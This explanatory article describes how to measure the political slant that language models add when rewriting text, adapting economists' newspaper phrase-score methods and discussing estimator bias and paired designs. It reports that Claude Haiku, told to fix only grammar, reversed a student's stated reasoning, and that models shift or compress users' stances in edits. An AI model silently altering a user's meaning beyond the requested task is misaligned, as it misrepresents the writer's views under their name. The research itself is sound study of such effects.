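# Measuring the political slant that language models add when they rewrite text

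## What does it mean for a rewrite to add slant?

Political slant is the degree to which a text's wording or choice of sources resembles that of one political side rather than the other. Economists have measured the slant of newspapers for about two decades, mostly by comparing what newspapers print with what politicians say. When people ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to improve or shorten a text, the new version may lean further left or right than the original. Whether the methods developed for newspapers can measure this shift depends partly on how we define it.

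### Where people meet rewriting

Rewriting covers polishing (fixing grammar and smoothing sentences), paraphrasing, summarizing, and drafting from notes. Drafting is the most difficult case because a few bullet points contain little wording to compare with the result.

People often use language models to rewrite text. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations and found that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied, for instance by editing, translating or summarising it. A Springer Nature survey of researchers, cited in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), found that 28% had used such tools for editing and 8% for drafting.

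Platforms have also built rewriting into their own pages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) lists post improvement on LinkedIn, video summaries on YouTube and explanations of posts on X. In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

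Writers mostly don't check a model's text very closely before it goes out under their name, so they may miss a political shift. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote opinion paragraphs and were then asked to edit a model's version until it reflected their view. They changed the model's text only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. People may take more care when their job or reputation is at stake, but much of what a model adds probably stays in the final text.

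### Slant, stance, framing and tone

A rewrite can change the politics of a text in several ways, and a measure that detects one may miss the others. The invented text below is about the American tax on property that people leave when they die, and each new version of it changes one thing.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The estate tax raises a modest sum, and only a few families pay it. Congress should keep it. |
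| New slant | The death tax raises a modest sum, and only a few families pay it. Congress should keep it. |
| New stance | The estate tax raises a modest sum, and only a few families pay it. Congress should abolish it. |
| New framing | The estate tax has been law for generations, and lawyers know its rules. Congress should keep it. |
| New tone | It is a dismal subject, but the estate tax raises a modest sum, and only a few families pay it. Congress should keep it. |

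Republicans in Congress favour the phrase "death tax", while Democrats favour "estate tax" (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*). If a rewrite replaces "estate tax" with "death tax" in a text that argues for keeping the tax, it moves the slant to the right, although the text still argues for the same policy. Few defenders of the tax would use "death tax" themselves, but an editing program that replaces terms without regard to who uses them could easily make that change.

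Stance is the position a text takes for or against a stated proposition, here that Congress should keep the tax. Changing one verb reverses the stance. Counting phrases associated with each party would not detect the change, because the text still contains "estate tax".

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to emphasize. The reframed version shifts the emphasis from money and who pays to continuity. Nakov and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Entman, point out that emphasis can distort a reader's view without any biased expression. Entman also used "slant" for framing that favours one side. The economists' sense of the word is narrower and easier to count, since it concerns only whose language the text resembles.

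Tone is the emotion that the writing conveys. The gloomy version supports the tax as much as the original does, so a program that scores text from positive to negative is a poor guide to political position. Bestvater and Monroe's *Sentiment is Not Stance* argues more generally that sentiment scores can capture the overall tone of a political text, but analysts usually want to measure its stance towards some target.

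Real edits are less clear-cut than those in the table. "Death tax" sounds both harsher and more Republican than "estate tax", so even a simple swap of one for the other changes tone as well as slant. A model can also change the meaning of a text when asked for only minor edits. In one example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so America is perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was told to fix only grammar. Without using any partisan vocabulary, it reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

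### Direction, size and compression

Write s(O) for the slant score of an original and s(R) for the score of its rewrite, on a scale where negative numbers lie to the left and positive numbers to the right. Then

added slant = s(R) − s(O).

If the original scores −0.6 and the rewrite −0.2, the added slant is +0.4. The sign gives the direction, here rightward, and the absolute value gives the size. The rewrite still leans left, but less than the original. Both texts must be scored on the same scale, with the same phrases and weights, or a change in the scale will be mistaken for a change in the text.

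With many pairs of texts the obvious summary is the average added slant, and it can mislead badly. Suppose a model pulls every text part of the way towards one point. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a formula for this in their model of how opinions spread through a network, and it serves for slant too:

s(R) = m · s(O) + (1 − m) · ν

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the point that the rewriting leaves where it is, and m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a text's distance from ν that survives. Subtracting s(O) from both sides gives

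added slant = (1 − m) · (ν − s(O)).

In compression, texts on either side of ν move toward it, and the most distant move furthest. For example, if four originals have slants of −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6, with m = 0.5 and ν = 0, the added slants are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. These average zero, but the average size of the shift is 0.2, and the gap between the outermost two texts halves.

The average also depends on which texts the researcher chose. The same model appears to push text rightward by 0.2 when run on only the two left-leaning originals, and leftward by 0.2 when run on only the other two. Both results are correct for those texts, but neither describes how the model treats text in general. A study therefore needs to report the movement separately for originals from each side, along with the change in spread.

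An average can also hide the opposite pattern, in which texts move away from the middle. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave models one of five positions on 112 debate propositions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument. A second call to the same model then read the position back from the argument alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the position read back matched the assigned one 99.6% of the time for strong agreement and 98.2% for strong disagreement, but only 14.7% for mild agreement and 13.6% for mild disagreement. The largest kind of drift in the study was from a mild position to the strong one on the same side, and such shifts cancel when researchers average over both sides. These figures are for stance, and the models drafted arguments from an assigned position rather than editing existing text. A small comparison with human readers suggested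 that both the writing and the reading contributed to the drift.

Abdulhai and colleagues found something closer to compression, with opinions moving toward the middle. They asked 100 people to write on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a model to use as they liked. Extensive use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no firm view may be the most willing to let it write for them. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, found that readers judged writers' political opinions to be more extreme when a model had helped, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The published evidence therefore points both toward the middle and away from it, probably because the tasks differ, and either pattern can occur with an average slant near zero.

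Summaries raise a similar issue. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) fed models equal shares of left, centre and right-leaning news and classified the leaning of the summaries. It reports that the centre made up a third of the input but only 4% to 22% of the output. A single left-right average would not show the drop in the centre's share.

### Why no neutral point is needed

Calling a text biased means claiming that it departs from something. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this point about a well-known study by Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo, which scored news outlets by comparing the think tanks they cited with those that members of Congress cited. Gelman wrote in the blog post *Measuring media bias* that "bias" implies "a deviation from some unbiased position or truth", and did not think the study measured one. The study measured how closely outlets resembled politicians. Puglisi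 and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, similarly judge that the methods in much of the later literature are fairly convincing at placing outlets relative to one another and to politicians.

The theory of media bias has the same limit. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) compare three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News said that American forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis". The New York Times reported "as many as 54 insurgents" killed and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians. A reader can rank these reports by slant without being able to say which of them, if any, is neutral. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore define bias as a relation between two ways of reporting the same facts, and say that the term "unbiased" is meaningful only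 in special cases.

Comparing a rewrite with its original doesn't require agreement on where the political centre lies. Suppose two researchers place the centre differently, so that one adds a constant c to every score. That researcher calculates the added slant as (s(R) + c) − (s(O) + c), which equals s(R) − s(O), the other researcher's result. Both can therefore agree that an edit moved a text 0.4 to the right. They need a neutral point only if they want to say that the edit made the text fairer or more balanced.

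Rewriting is also close to one of those special cases. Gentzkow and colleagues allow that when a report could in principle reproduce the facts exactly, there is a truthful benchmark and the amount of departure from it is meaningful. When someone asks a model to polish a text, the original is that benchmark, because the model could have returned it unchanged. A summary has no such benchmark, because it has to leave things out, and two summaries can omit different facts without either being the faithful one. The subtraction can still be done for summaries, but a score of zero no longer means that the model left the text's politics unchanged.

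### Asking the model is not enough

The opinions a model gives when asked about topics such as gun control or abortion only partly predict which way its edits lean, so collecting them is easier than measuring the edits but not a substitute for it. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the two while studying how models edit social media posts. They found a correlation of 0.41 between the opinion a model gave on a topic and the shift its edits introduced, so the opinions accounted for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models gave favorable opinions but tended to edit posts against it.

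The stated opinions are not very stable either. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models the same questions in one side's contested vocabulary and then in the other's. Among seven models with downloadable weights, the expressed position reversed in 24% of multiple-choice pairs and about 10% of free-text pairs. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the prompts for nine models on 24 issues, and the stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases. Even a perfectly stable opinion would at best locate ν, the point towards which a model pulls, but not m, which determines how hard it pulls.

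Researchers score the texts themselves with three kinds of measure. The first counts phrases or citations and compares them with those of politicians. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) used this method to measure whether a newspaper's language was closer to a congressional Republican's or a Democrat's. The second uses either a stance classifier (a program trained on labelled examples to tell "for" from "against") or a model judge (a language model prompted to rate the text). The third uses human ratings, such as those Röttger and colleagues collected from 10,017 readers who didn't know that a model had written some of the paragraphs. Only the phrase and citation counts measure slant in the strict sense. Classifiers, model judges and human ratings more often measure stance, so two measures can give different but correct results for the same edit.

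## How do economists turn word choice into a slant score?

Gentzkow and Shapiro built the best-known phrase score to find out whether American newspapers follow their readers' politics or their owners'. They needed to score several hundred papers, far more than they could read. So they treated each newspaper as if it were a member of Congress and estimated, from its vocabulary alone, how Republican that member's constituency would be.

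### Choosing the phrases

The economists used the Congressional Record for 2005, the official transcript of debates in the House and Senate. A script matched each passage to its speaker, removed very common words such as "to" and "the", and reduced the remaining words to their stems, so "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror" and counted as one phrase. The script then counted how often members of each party used each phrase of two or three words.

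The counts for "death tax" and "estate tax" show how much the parties' word choices can differ. Conservative opponents of the tax coined "death tax". A senior Republican staffer recalled having to train members to say it, and the training seems to have worked.

| Speakers in Congress, 2005 | "Death tax" | "Estate tax" | "Death tax" as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 365 | 46 | 89% |
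| Democrats | 35 | 195 | 15% |

The Record contains millions of different phrases, too many to look up in newspaper archives, so Gentzkow and Shapiro cut the list to 1,000. They first dropped phrases that were too rare or too common in newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005, keeping two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 headlines and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. This removed procedural phrases such as "yield the remainder of my time" and stock phrases such as "third quarter". They admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but tighter ones gave similar results.

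They then ranked the surviving phrases by how unevenly the parties use them. Let r and d be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The ranking uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which the paper writes as

χ² = (r·D′ − d·R′)² / [(r + d)(r + R′)(d + D′)(R′ + D′)].

The textbook version also multiplies this by the total number of phrases spoken, which does not change the ranking because the total is the same for every phrase of a given length. If the two parties speak about the same amount and the phrase is a tiny part of what they say, the textbook version is roughly (r − d)²/(r + d). That gives 272 for "death tax" and 92 for "estate tax". A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat used gets 1, the average value that chance alone would produce. Ranking by the ratio of Republican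 to Democratic uses would have put that phrase at the top, because its ratio is infinite, while the ratio for "death tax" is about 10. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-ranking phrases of each length.

Some of the phrases on the list are rival names for the same thing. A 2005 memo by the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts", never "private accounts", when discussing President Bush's plan for Social Security. "Personal accounts" came out as strongly Republican and "private accounts" as strongly Democratic. Other phrases mostly reflect the speaker's topic. "Stem cell" and "natural gas" are on the Republican side, while "credit card" and "Rosa Parks" are on the Democratic side. A program that polishes a paragraph may swap one name for another but will rarely change the topic, so only part of the list can be used to measure the effect of polishing.

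### From phrases to a score

The next step is to give each member of Congress a number for ideology. Gentzkow and Shapiro used y, George W. Bush's share of the 2004 two-party vote in the member's district or state. It correlates highly with standard measures built from members' roll-call votes.

They also turned each member's phrase counts into shares. The share f_p is the number of times the member used phrase p, divided by the number of times the member used any of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase they then fitted a straight line across all members:

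f_p = a_p + b_p·y + error.

The intercept a_p is the share that the line predicts for a member from a place where nobody voted for Bush. The slope b_p is the phrase weight, which is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more and negative if they use it less.

A newspaper has phrase shares but no constituency, so the method runs the lines backwards. It looks for the value of y at which the 1,000 predicted shares, a_p + b_p·y, come closest to the newspaper's actual shares. "Closest" means the smallest sum of squared gaps, Σ(f_p − a_p − b_p·y)². Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero and solving gives the newspaper's score:

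s = Σ b_p(f_p − a_p) / Σ b_p².

The numerator subtracts each phrase's intercept from the newspaper's use of that phrase, multiplies the difference by the phrase's weight, and adds up the results, so a phrase with a weight of zero has no effect. The denominator converts the total into units of vote share. A score of 0.47 means the newspaper writes the way a member of Congress would speak if Bush had won 47% of the vote in the member's constituency.

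The score is correct on average if a newspaper's phrase shares follow the congressional lines, apart from errors unrelated to the phrase weights. That assumption can fail. For example, a newspaper in a gas-producing county will print "natural gas" often regardless of its politics, and a few phrases like that could push its score to the right.

The formula is easier to follow with only two phrases. Treat each party as a single speaker, and set y to 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans. From the table, "death tax" then has an intercept of 0.152 and a weight of 0.736, and "estate tax" has an intercept of 0.848 and a weight of −0.736. In 2005 the Washington Times, a conservative paper, used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax", which makes the shares 0.435 for "death tax" and 0.565 for "estate tax". Its score is

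[0.736 × (0.435 − 0.152) + (−0.736) × (0.565 − 0.848)] / (0.736² + 0.736²) = 0.38,

a little over a third of the way from the Democrats to the Republicans. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often, and its score is −0.11, to the left of the average Democrat. Few readers would place the Post there. With only two phrases, the habits of one copy desk can decide the result, and the full index relies on its 1,000 phrases to average such habits out.

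Each phrase's share is its fraction of all uses of the 1,000 phrases, not of all words, so the score depends only on how often each phrase appears relative to the others. A paper that prints twice as much partisan language in the same proportions gets the same score. A text that contains none of the phrases has no score, since its shares would be zero divided by zero. This problem never arises for newspapers, because the average paper used the phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005.

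### How well the score works

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily newspapers, which had 74% of American daily circulation, after leaving out the *Chicago Defender* as an extreme outlier. For each paper, they counted the articles that contained each phrase, excluding opinion pieces and Associated Press stories where the archives allowed it. An audit of seven phrases showed that this filtering was imperfect. About 71% of the hits were news stories the paper had produced itself, but about half of the hits for "death tax" were, or might have been, opinion.

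The average newspaper scored 0.47, with a standard deviation of only about four percentage points of Bush vote. Because the scores vary so little, a shift that looks small in these units can be large relative to the differences between newspapers.

The researchers first tested the score on members of Congress, for whom they already had a measure of ideology. Scores computed from members' speeches had a correlation of 0.61 with Bush's vote share. Squaring this gives 0.37, so ideology accounts for 37% of the variation in the scores and the rest is noise. Even this may overstate the method's accuracy, because the phrase weights came from the same speeches.

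Newspapers have no known true slant to check the scores against, so Gentzkow and Shapiro compared their scores with reader ratings on the website Mondo Times, which range from liberal to conservative. The correlation was 0.40 among papers with at least two ratings and at least 25,000 uses of the phrases. That is modest, but the ratings are a poor benchmark because most papers had only a few and the raters were judging opinion pages as well as news.

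Some indirect evidence suggests that the noise estimate is about right for newspapers too. The study measured how much more strongly Republican areas prefer right-leaning papers than Democratic areas do. Noise in the slant score shrinks this measured difference, and if 63% of the variation in the score is noise, removing it should make the difference about 2.7 times as large. When the researchers used the politics of each paper's home market to correct for noise, the difference became 2.6 times as large.

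A score this noisy can still support conclusions about hundreds of newspapers. In the study, readers' politics explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and owners explained very little. But the 63% comes from speakers with a whole year of speeches each, and a single page of text has far fewer phrases to average over.

### When chance looks like partisanship

The 2010 index uses the same speeches to select its phrases and estimate their weights, so some phrases may be on the list by chance. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) showed how serious this problem can become in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*. To find out whether Republicans and Democrats speak more differently today than in the past, they counted 508,352 two-word phrases in the speeches of 7,732 members of Congress from 1873 to 2016.

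They define partisanship as the ease with which a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that the two parties are equally likely. Let q_R(j) and q_D(j) be the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j. After hearing it, the listener should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρ(j) = q_R(j) / [q_R(j) + q_D(j)].

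Partisanship, written π, is the probability that the listener can expect to assign to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ q_R(j)·ρ(j) + ½ Σ q_D(j)·[1 − ρ(j)].

The measure equals 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common. If the only phrases were "death tax" and "estate tax", the 2005 counts would give 0.77.

Estimating π directly from the phrase frequencies in the transcripts tends to overstate partisanship when phrases are rare. If the parties speak identically but the vocabulary is so large that each phrase occurs only once, then only one party has said any given phrase. Every ρ(j) is therefore 0 or 1, and the estimate of π is 1, the highest possible partisanship. If the parties still speak identically and speak the same amount, but each phrase occurs k times, the estimate averages about 0.5 + 1/(2k), which is 0.75 for two uses, 0.55 for ten and 0.505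 for a hundred. In the actual data, a phrase occurs about eight times per Congress on average, and 99% of phrases occur fewer than 200 times.

The error arises because the formula multiplies q_R(j) by ρ(j), and the same chance variation affects both. If Republicans happen to use a phrase more than they usually would, this raises both values.

To measure this bias in practice, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned each speaker a party at random and ran the estimate again. With random labels the true value of π is 0.5, so any excess is bias. The plug-in estimate was far above 0.5, and over 140 years it rose and fell much as the estimate with real labels did. Most of the apparent change in partisanship came from differences in how much speech each Congress left on record. A substantial bias remained even after they dropped rare phrases making up 99% of the vocabulary.

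Other measures failed the same test. A 2012 index by Jensen, Naidu and colleagues suggested that the parties' language was at least as polarised in earlier periods as in recent years, but it also showed a decline from a high early level when the party labels were random. Peterson and Spirling measured partisanship in the British House of Commons by how accurately machine-learning programs could identify a speaker's party, and their measure also showed partisanship in made-up data where speech had nothing to do with party. Comparisons of any two large sets of texts, including originals and rewrites, can have the same problem, and researchers can check for it by shuffling the labels.

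### Two ways to remove the bias

The simpler remedy is a leave-out estimator, which computes the listener's beliefs, ρ(j), for each speaker from everyone else's speech and applies them to the phrases that speaker used. Suppose party makes no difference to word choice and two speakers each use the same phrase once. The plug-in method gives 0.75 on average. With the leave-out method, the listener guesses each speaker's party from the other's and is right half the time, which gives the correct answer of 0.5. Phrases that only one speaker uses drop out. When Gentzkow and colleagues shuffled the party labels, the leave-out estimator stayed close to 0.5 throughout the period.

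The leave-out method has limits, though. It does not directly produce a weight for each phrase, and it cannot allow for other reasons why speakers differ. Southerners may use some phrases more than New Englanders do, for instance, and if the regions also favour different parties, a regional habit will look like a partisan one. The researchers therefore preferred a second estimator, which models the probability of each phrase as

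q(j) proportional to exp(α_j + γ_j·x + φ_j·P).

α_j reflects the phrase's general popularity, and x stands for the speaker's state, region, gender and chamber, and whether the speaker's party holds the majority. P is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. φ_j is the effect of party on the use of the phrase and serves the same purpose as b_p in the 2010 index.

To protect against noise, the fitting procedure adds a penalty, λ_j·|φ_j|, known as a lasso, for every party effect that differs from zero. It gives a phrase a non-zero φ_j only if this improves the fit by more than the penalty. Phrases with little evidence of a party effect get a φ_j of exactly zero, and the other effects shrink towards zero. The penalised estimator also showed very little bias when the labels were shuffled.

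Both corrected estimators reverse the historical trend. Under the penalised estimates, a listener who heard one minute of speech, about 33 phrases, would on average assign a probability of 0.54 to the speaker's true party in 1873–75, 0.57 in 1989–90 and 0.73 in 2007–09. The corrected methods also held up when the researchers learned the phrases' partisanship from four-fifths of the speakers and tested it on the remaining fifth, whereas the plug-in method had greatly overstated how well a listener would do.

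Even 0.73 leaves plenty of doubt, even though these are professional partisans in a very partisan period. Two sentences by an ordinary writer will usually reveal much less about their politics.

The researchers sorted phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes and immigration, and found that most of the growth since the 1990s in the gap between the parties' language came from how they talk about a given topic, with a smaller part from which topics they choose. This helps in measuring rewrites because an edit can make a text's wording more or less partisan without changing its subject.

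The scores are much worse at ranking people within a party. Across all members, the correlation between how Republican their speech was and how conservatively they voted was 0.54, but it fell to 0.13 after the researchers controlled for party. Among members who spoke more, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.21. Rewriting a moderate conservative's text to make it hard-line might therefore barely change its phrase score.

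Phrase weights also go out of date. "American people" leaned Democratic in the Congress of 2007–08 and Republican in that of 2015–16. "Tax relief" and "minimum wage" both shifted between the parties before they became reliable party markers in the 1990s and 2000s. A study that scored texts from 2026 with weights from 2005 would measure how closely they resemble the language of politicians two decades earlier.

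### Scoring single articles

The 2010 index gives one score to a whole newspaper, while a rewrite is a single text. Even for newspapers, a single score hides large differences between articles. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on expert ratings and applied it to about a million articles from 2019. They found that about 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

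In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020) adapted the 2019 model of congressional speech to score individual articles. They wanted to know whether local newspapers move to the right when more people in their area watch Fox News. Their main sample contains 15.1 million articles from 718 local papers between 2005 and 2008, though they had only about the first 80 words of each.

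They fitted the penalised model to about 183,000 congressional speeches from the same years, with party as the only explanatory variable. To enter the vocabulary, a two-word phrase had to appear in the newspapers as well as in Congress. It also had to occur in at least 0.1% of one party's speeches and at least 0.01% of both parties' speeches, which excludes phrases that only one side ever uses. This left 14,224 phrases. The score of an article is then

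s = Σ f_b·φ_b,

where f_b is phrase b's share of all the vocabulary phrases in the article, and φ_b is its weight from the speeches. A positive score means that the article leans Republican, and a negative one that it leans Democratic.

This formula is simpler than the one from 2010. It does not invert any fitted lines, so its unit is an average phrase weight rather than a share of the vote. In the 2010 index, b_p measures a change in a phrase's share of speech, so phrases that politicians use often tend to have the largest weights. In the newer model, φ_b is the logarithm of a ratio. "Death tax" has a weight of 2.48, which means that Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to use it, relative to other phrases. "Gun safety" has a weight of −3.55, which means that Democrats were about 35 times as likely to use it, on the same relative measure. A rare phrase can therefore have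 a very large weight if its few users come mostly from one party.

Widmer and colleagues tested the model on the speeches it had learned from. It identified the speaker's party correctly 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for always guessing "Democrat". It labelled 71% of Republican speeches as Republican, but also 42% of Democratic ones. On cable news, it labelled 48% of Fox News transcripts as Republican and 34% of those from the more liberal MSNBC. In both cases, the model correctly gave the more conservative group a higher share of Republican labels, but its label for any one text is not very reliable.

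For their main analysis, the researchers measured a newspaper's slant as the percentage of its articles with a positive score. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and Fox News's channel number varies from place to place for largely arbitrary reasons, so the researchers used this variation to estimate how Fox viewing affects local papers. An increase of one standard deviation in Fox viewing moved local papers to the right by about half a standard deviation, or a little over a tenth of the gap between Republican and Democratic speeches. The effect was somewhat smaller and less certain when they averaged the raw scores instead of counting positive ones. A phrase score can thus detect a modest change in slant that comes from an outside cause, as a study of rewriting requires, but these researchers had millions of articles to average over.

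A single article's score can mislead because it may depend on one phrase. One of the most Democratic articles in the sample, from *The Roanoke Times*, argues that Virginia should not stop doctors from discussing gun safety with parents. Its score is −3.55, exactly the weight of "gun safety", so probably no other phrase in the excerpt counted. The label fits that article. But an article in the *Chattanooga Times Free Press* about Israel's security wall scored 2.50, which is the weight of "harm come", the stemmed form of a phrase in "all the supposed harm that comes to". Republicans in Congress happened to use those words more than Democrats did. If a model had changed "harm that comes to" to "damage suffered by", the article's score would probably have dropped to zero, and the edit would have looked like a large move to the left.

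## How would a phrase score be applied to an original and its rewrite?

The score of a single short text is unreliable, as the article about Israel's security wall showed. But a researcher studying rewriting needs only the average difference between originals and rewrites, which is easier to measure because much of what distorts a text's score distorts both versions equally. The researcher can therefore use a paired design, scoring each original and its own rewrites on one scale and analysing the differences.

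### Setting up the pairs

The originals should include texts from both sides, or compression will look like a push in one direction. The author's party or a human rating of the text is a better guide to its side than the outlet that published it. Braghieri and colleagues found that at least half of the articles from the New York Times, and at least half of those from Fox News, were neutral or leaned against the outlet's average. The originals should also differ widely in slant, because compression barely moves texts that start near the middle. Opinion pieces help with this, since 43% of them in the same study were at least 2 points from the centre on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2% of other articles.

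The researcher then uses recent political speeches to set the phrases and their weights before generating any rewrites. If the researcher instead searched for phrases that distinguish the rewrites from the originals, some would turn up by chance. Chance differences are also why small samples exaggerate partisanship.

Some phrases on a typical list have no substitute that a model could use. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) had an experienced copy editor review Gentzkow and Shapiro's 1,000 phrases. The editor found substitutes for 638 of them, but not for others such as "Saddam Hussein" and "Endangered Species Act". A model that polishes a text will probably keep such phrases, though a summary can drop them. Scoring every text twice, once with the full list and once with only the replaceable phrases, helps separate changes of wording from changes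 of topic.

Language models usually produce a different text each time, so one rewrite per original is not enough to show what a model tends to do with it. Suppose there are n originals with k rewrites each. Let τ² be the variance of the typical added slant from one original to another, and σ² the variance among rewrites of the same original. The standard error of the average added slant is then

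√[(τ² + σ²/k) / n].

Extra rewrites of each text reduce only the second term, while extra originals reduce both. If τ and σ were both 0.2 (invented figures), five rewrites of each of 100 texts would give a standard error of 0.022, and one rewrite of each of 500 texts would give 0.013. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on originals and make just enough rewrites of each to see how much they vary.

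Researchers must also cluster the standard errors by original, treating each original and all its rewrites as a single unit. Five rewrites of one essay share its topic and vocabulary, so they are not independent evidence. In the example, a researcher who treated the 500 rewrites of 100 texts as independent would report a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.022, which is much too small. Gentzkow and Shapiro took the same precaution when they studied who buys which newspaper, allowing errors to be correlated across all the zip codes that one paper serves.

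### What the subtraction leaves

Let f_p be phrase p's share of the scored phrases in the original and f′_p its share in the rewrite. With the newspaper formula, the added slant is

s(R) − s(O) = Σ b_p(f′_p − a_p) / Σ b_p² − Σ b_p(f_p − a_p) / Σ b_p²

= Σ b_p(f′_p − f_p) / Σ b_p².

Subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's cancels the intercepts a_p and anything else that adds the same amount to both scores. For example, the rightward push from "natural gas" in an article about drilling cancels if the phrase makes up the same share of both versions. A mistake in a phrase's weight does not cancel when the rewrite changes that phrase, so rewording "harm that comes to" would still look like a move to the left.

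Here is an invented example with only two scored phrases, a right-leaning one with a weight of +2 and a left-leaning one with a weight of −2. The original uses the first six times and the second four times, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. In the rewrite they are 0.2 and 0.8. The added slant is

[2 × (0.2 − 0.6) + (−2) × (0.8 − 0.4)] / [2² + (−2)²] = −1.6 / 8 = −0.20.

On Gentzkow and Shapiro's scale, which is measured in percentage points of Bush vote, the rewrite is 20 points to the left of the original. That is about five times the standard deviation among American newspapers.

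The total does not show how the model got there. It may have deleted scored phrases, swapped one for another, or inserted new ones. Because the score depends on shares, a deletion also changes the share of every phrase that remains, so the contributions are not simply the weights of the phrases involved. Let b̄ be the average weight of the scored phrases in the original, counting each use, and N′ the number of uses in the rewrite. Then

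added slant = [Σ_swapped (b_new − b_old) − Σ_deleted (b − b̄) + Σ_inserted (b − b̄)] / (N′ · Σ b_p²).

In the example, b̄ is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and at least three quite different rewrites give the same value.

| What the model does | Right-leaning uses left | Left-leaning uses | From deletions | From swaps | From insertions | Added slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps four right-leaning phrases for left-leaning ones | 2 | 8 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
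| Cuts five right-leaning phrases | 1 | 4 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Cuts four right-leaning phrases and adds four left-leaning ones elsewhere | 2 | 8 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

We would expect the first from a biased paraphrase and the second from a biased summary. In the second, the model writes no left-leaning phrase that wasn't already in the original. If a study reports the three contributions separately, readers can see which kind of change occurred.

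Under this formula, deleting a phrase shifts the score based on how the phrase compares with the rest of the text, not on which party uses it. If a model cuts a mildly Republican phrase from a strongly Republican text, the score moves to the right, even though the cut phrase was Republican.

### When a text has no scored phrases

A phrase score can't compare an original with its rewrite if either contains no phrase on the list. In *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, Greenstein and Zhu (2012) applied Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrases to 70,668 Wikipedia articles on American politics. Only 40.2% of the articles contained any of the phrases, and 40.6% of those contained just one. Article versions with at least one phrase averaged about four in some 1,900 words. Even at that rate, a 100-word social media post will usually have none.

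Greenstein and Zhu say that a text with none of the scored phrases can be read as having no slant, because it uses neither party's language, or as having an unknown slant. The newspaper formula returns 0.49 when every share is set to zero, and they treated this value as the neutral point for articles without phrases. In their regressions, they also corrected for some kinds of article being more likely than others to contain a phrase.

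The first reading, that a text with no listed phrases has no slant, is misleading for rewrites. Suppose an original uses "death tax" and the model writes "the tax on inheritances", which is not on the list. The text's score would move from the right to the centre. Paraphrasing tends to remove both parties' listed phrases because most ways of saying something are not on the list. Almost any paraphrasing program would therefore appear to compress slant, even if it left every text's politics unchanged.

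Shortening has a similar effect. A long text has more chances to include a partisan phrase, so a summary will tend to look more moderate than its original. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) found an effect of length when they compared 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same or nearly the same topic. The Wikipedia articles averaged 4,113 words and the Britannica articles 1,778. At least one scored phrase appeared in 73% of the Wikipedia articles and 34% of the Britannica articles. The average distance from neutral was 0.14 for Wikipedia and 0.07 for Britannica, but about two-thirds of this gap disappeared when Greenstein and Zhu controlled for length. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral.

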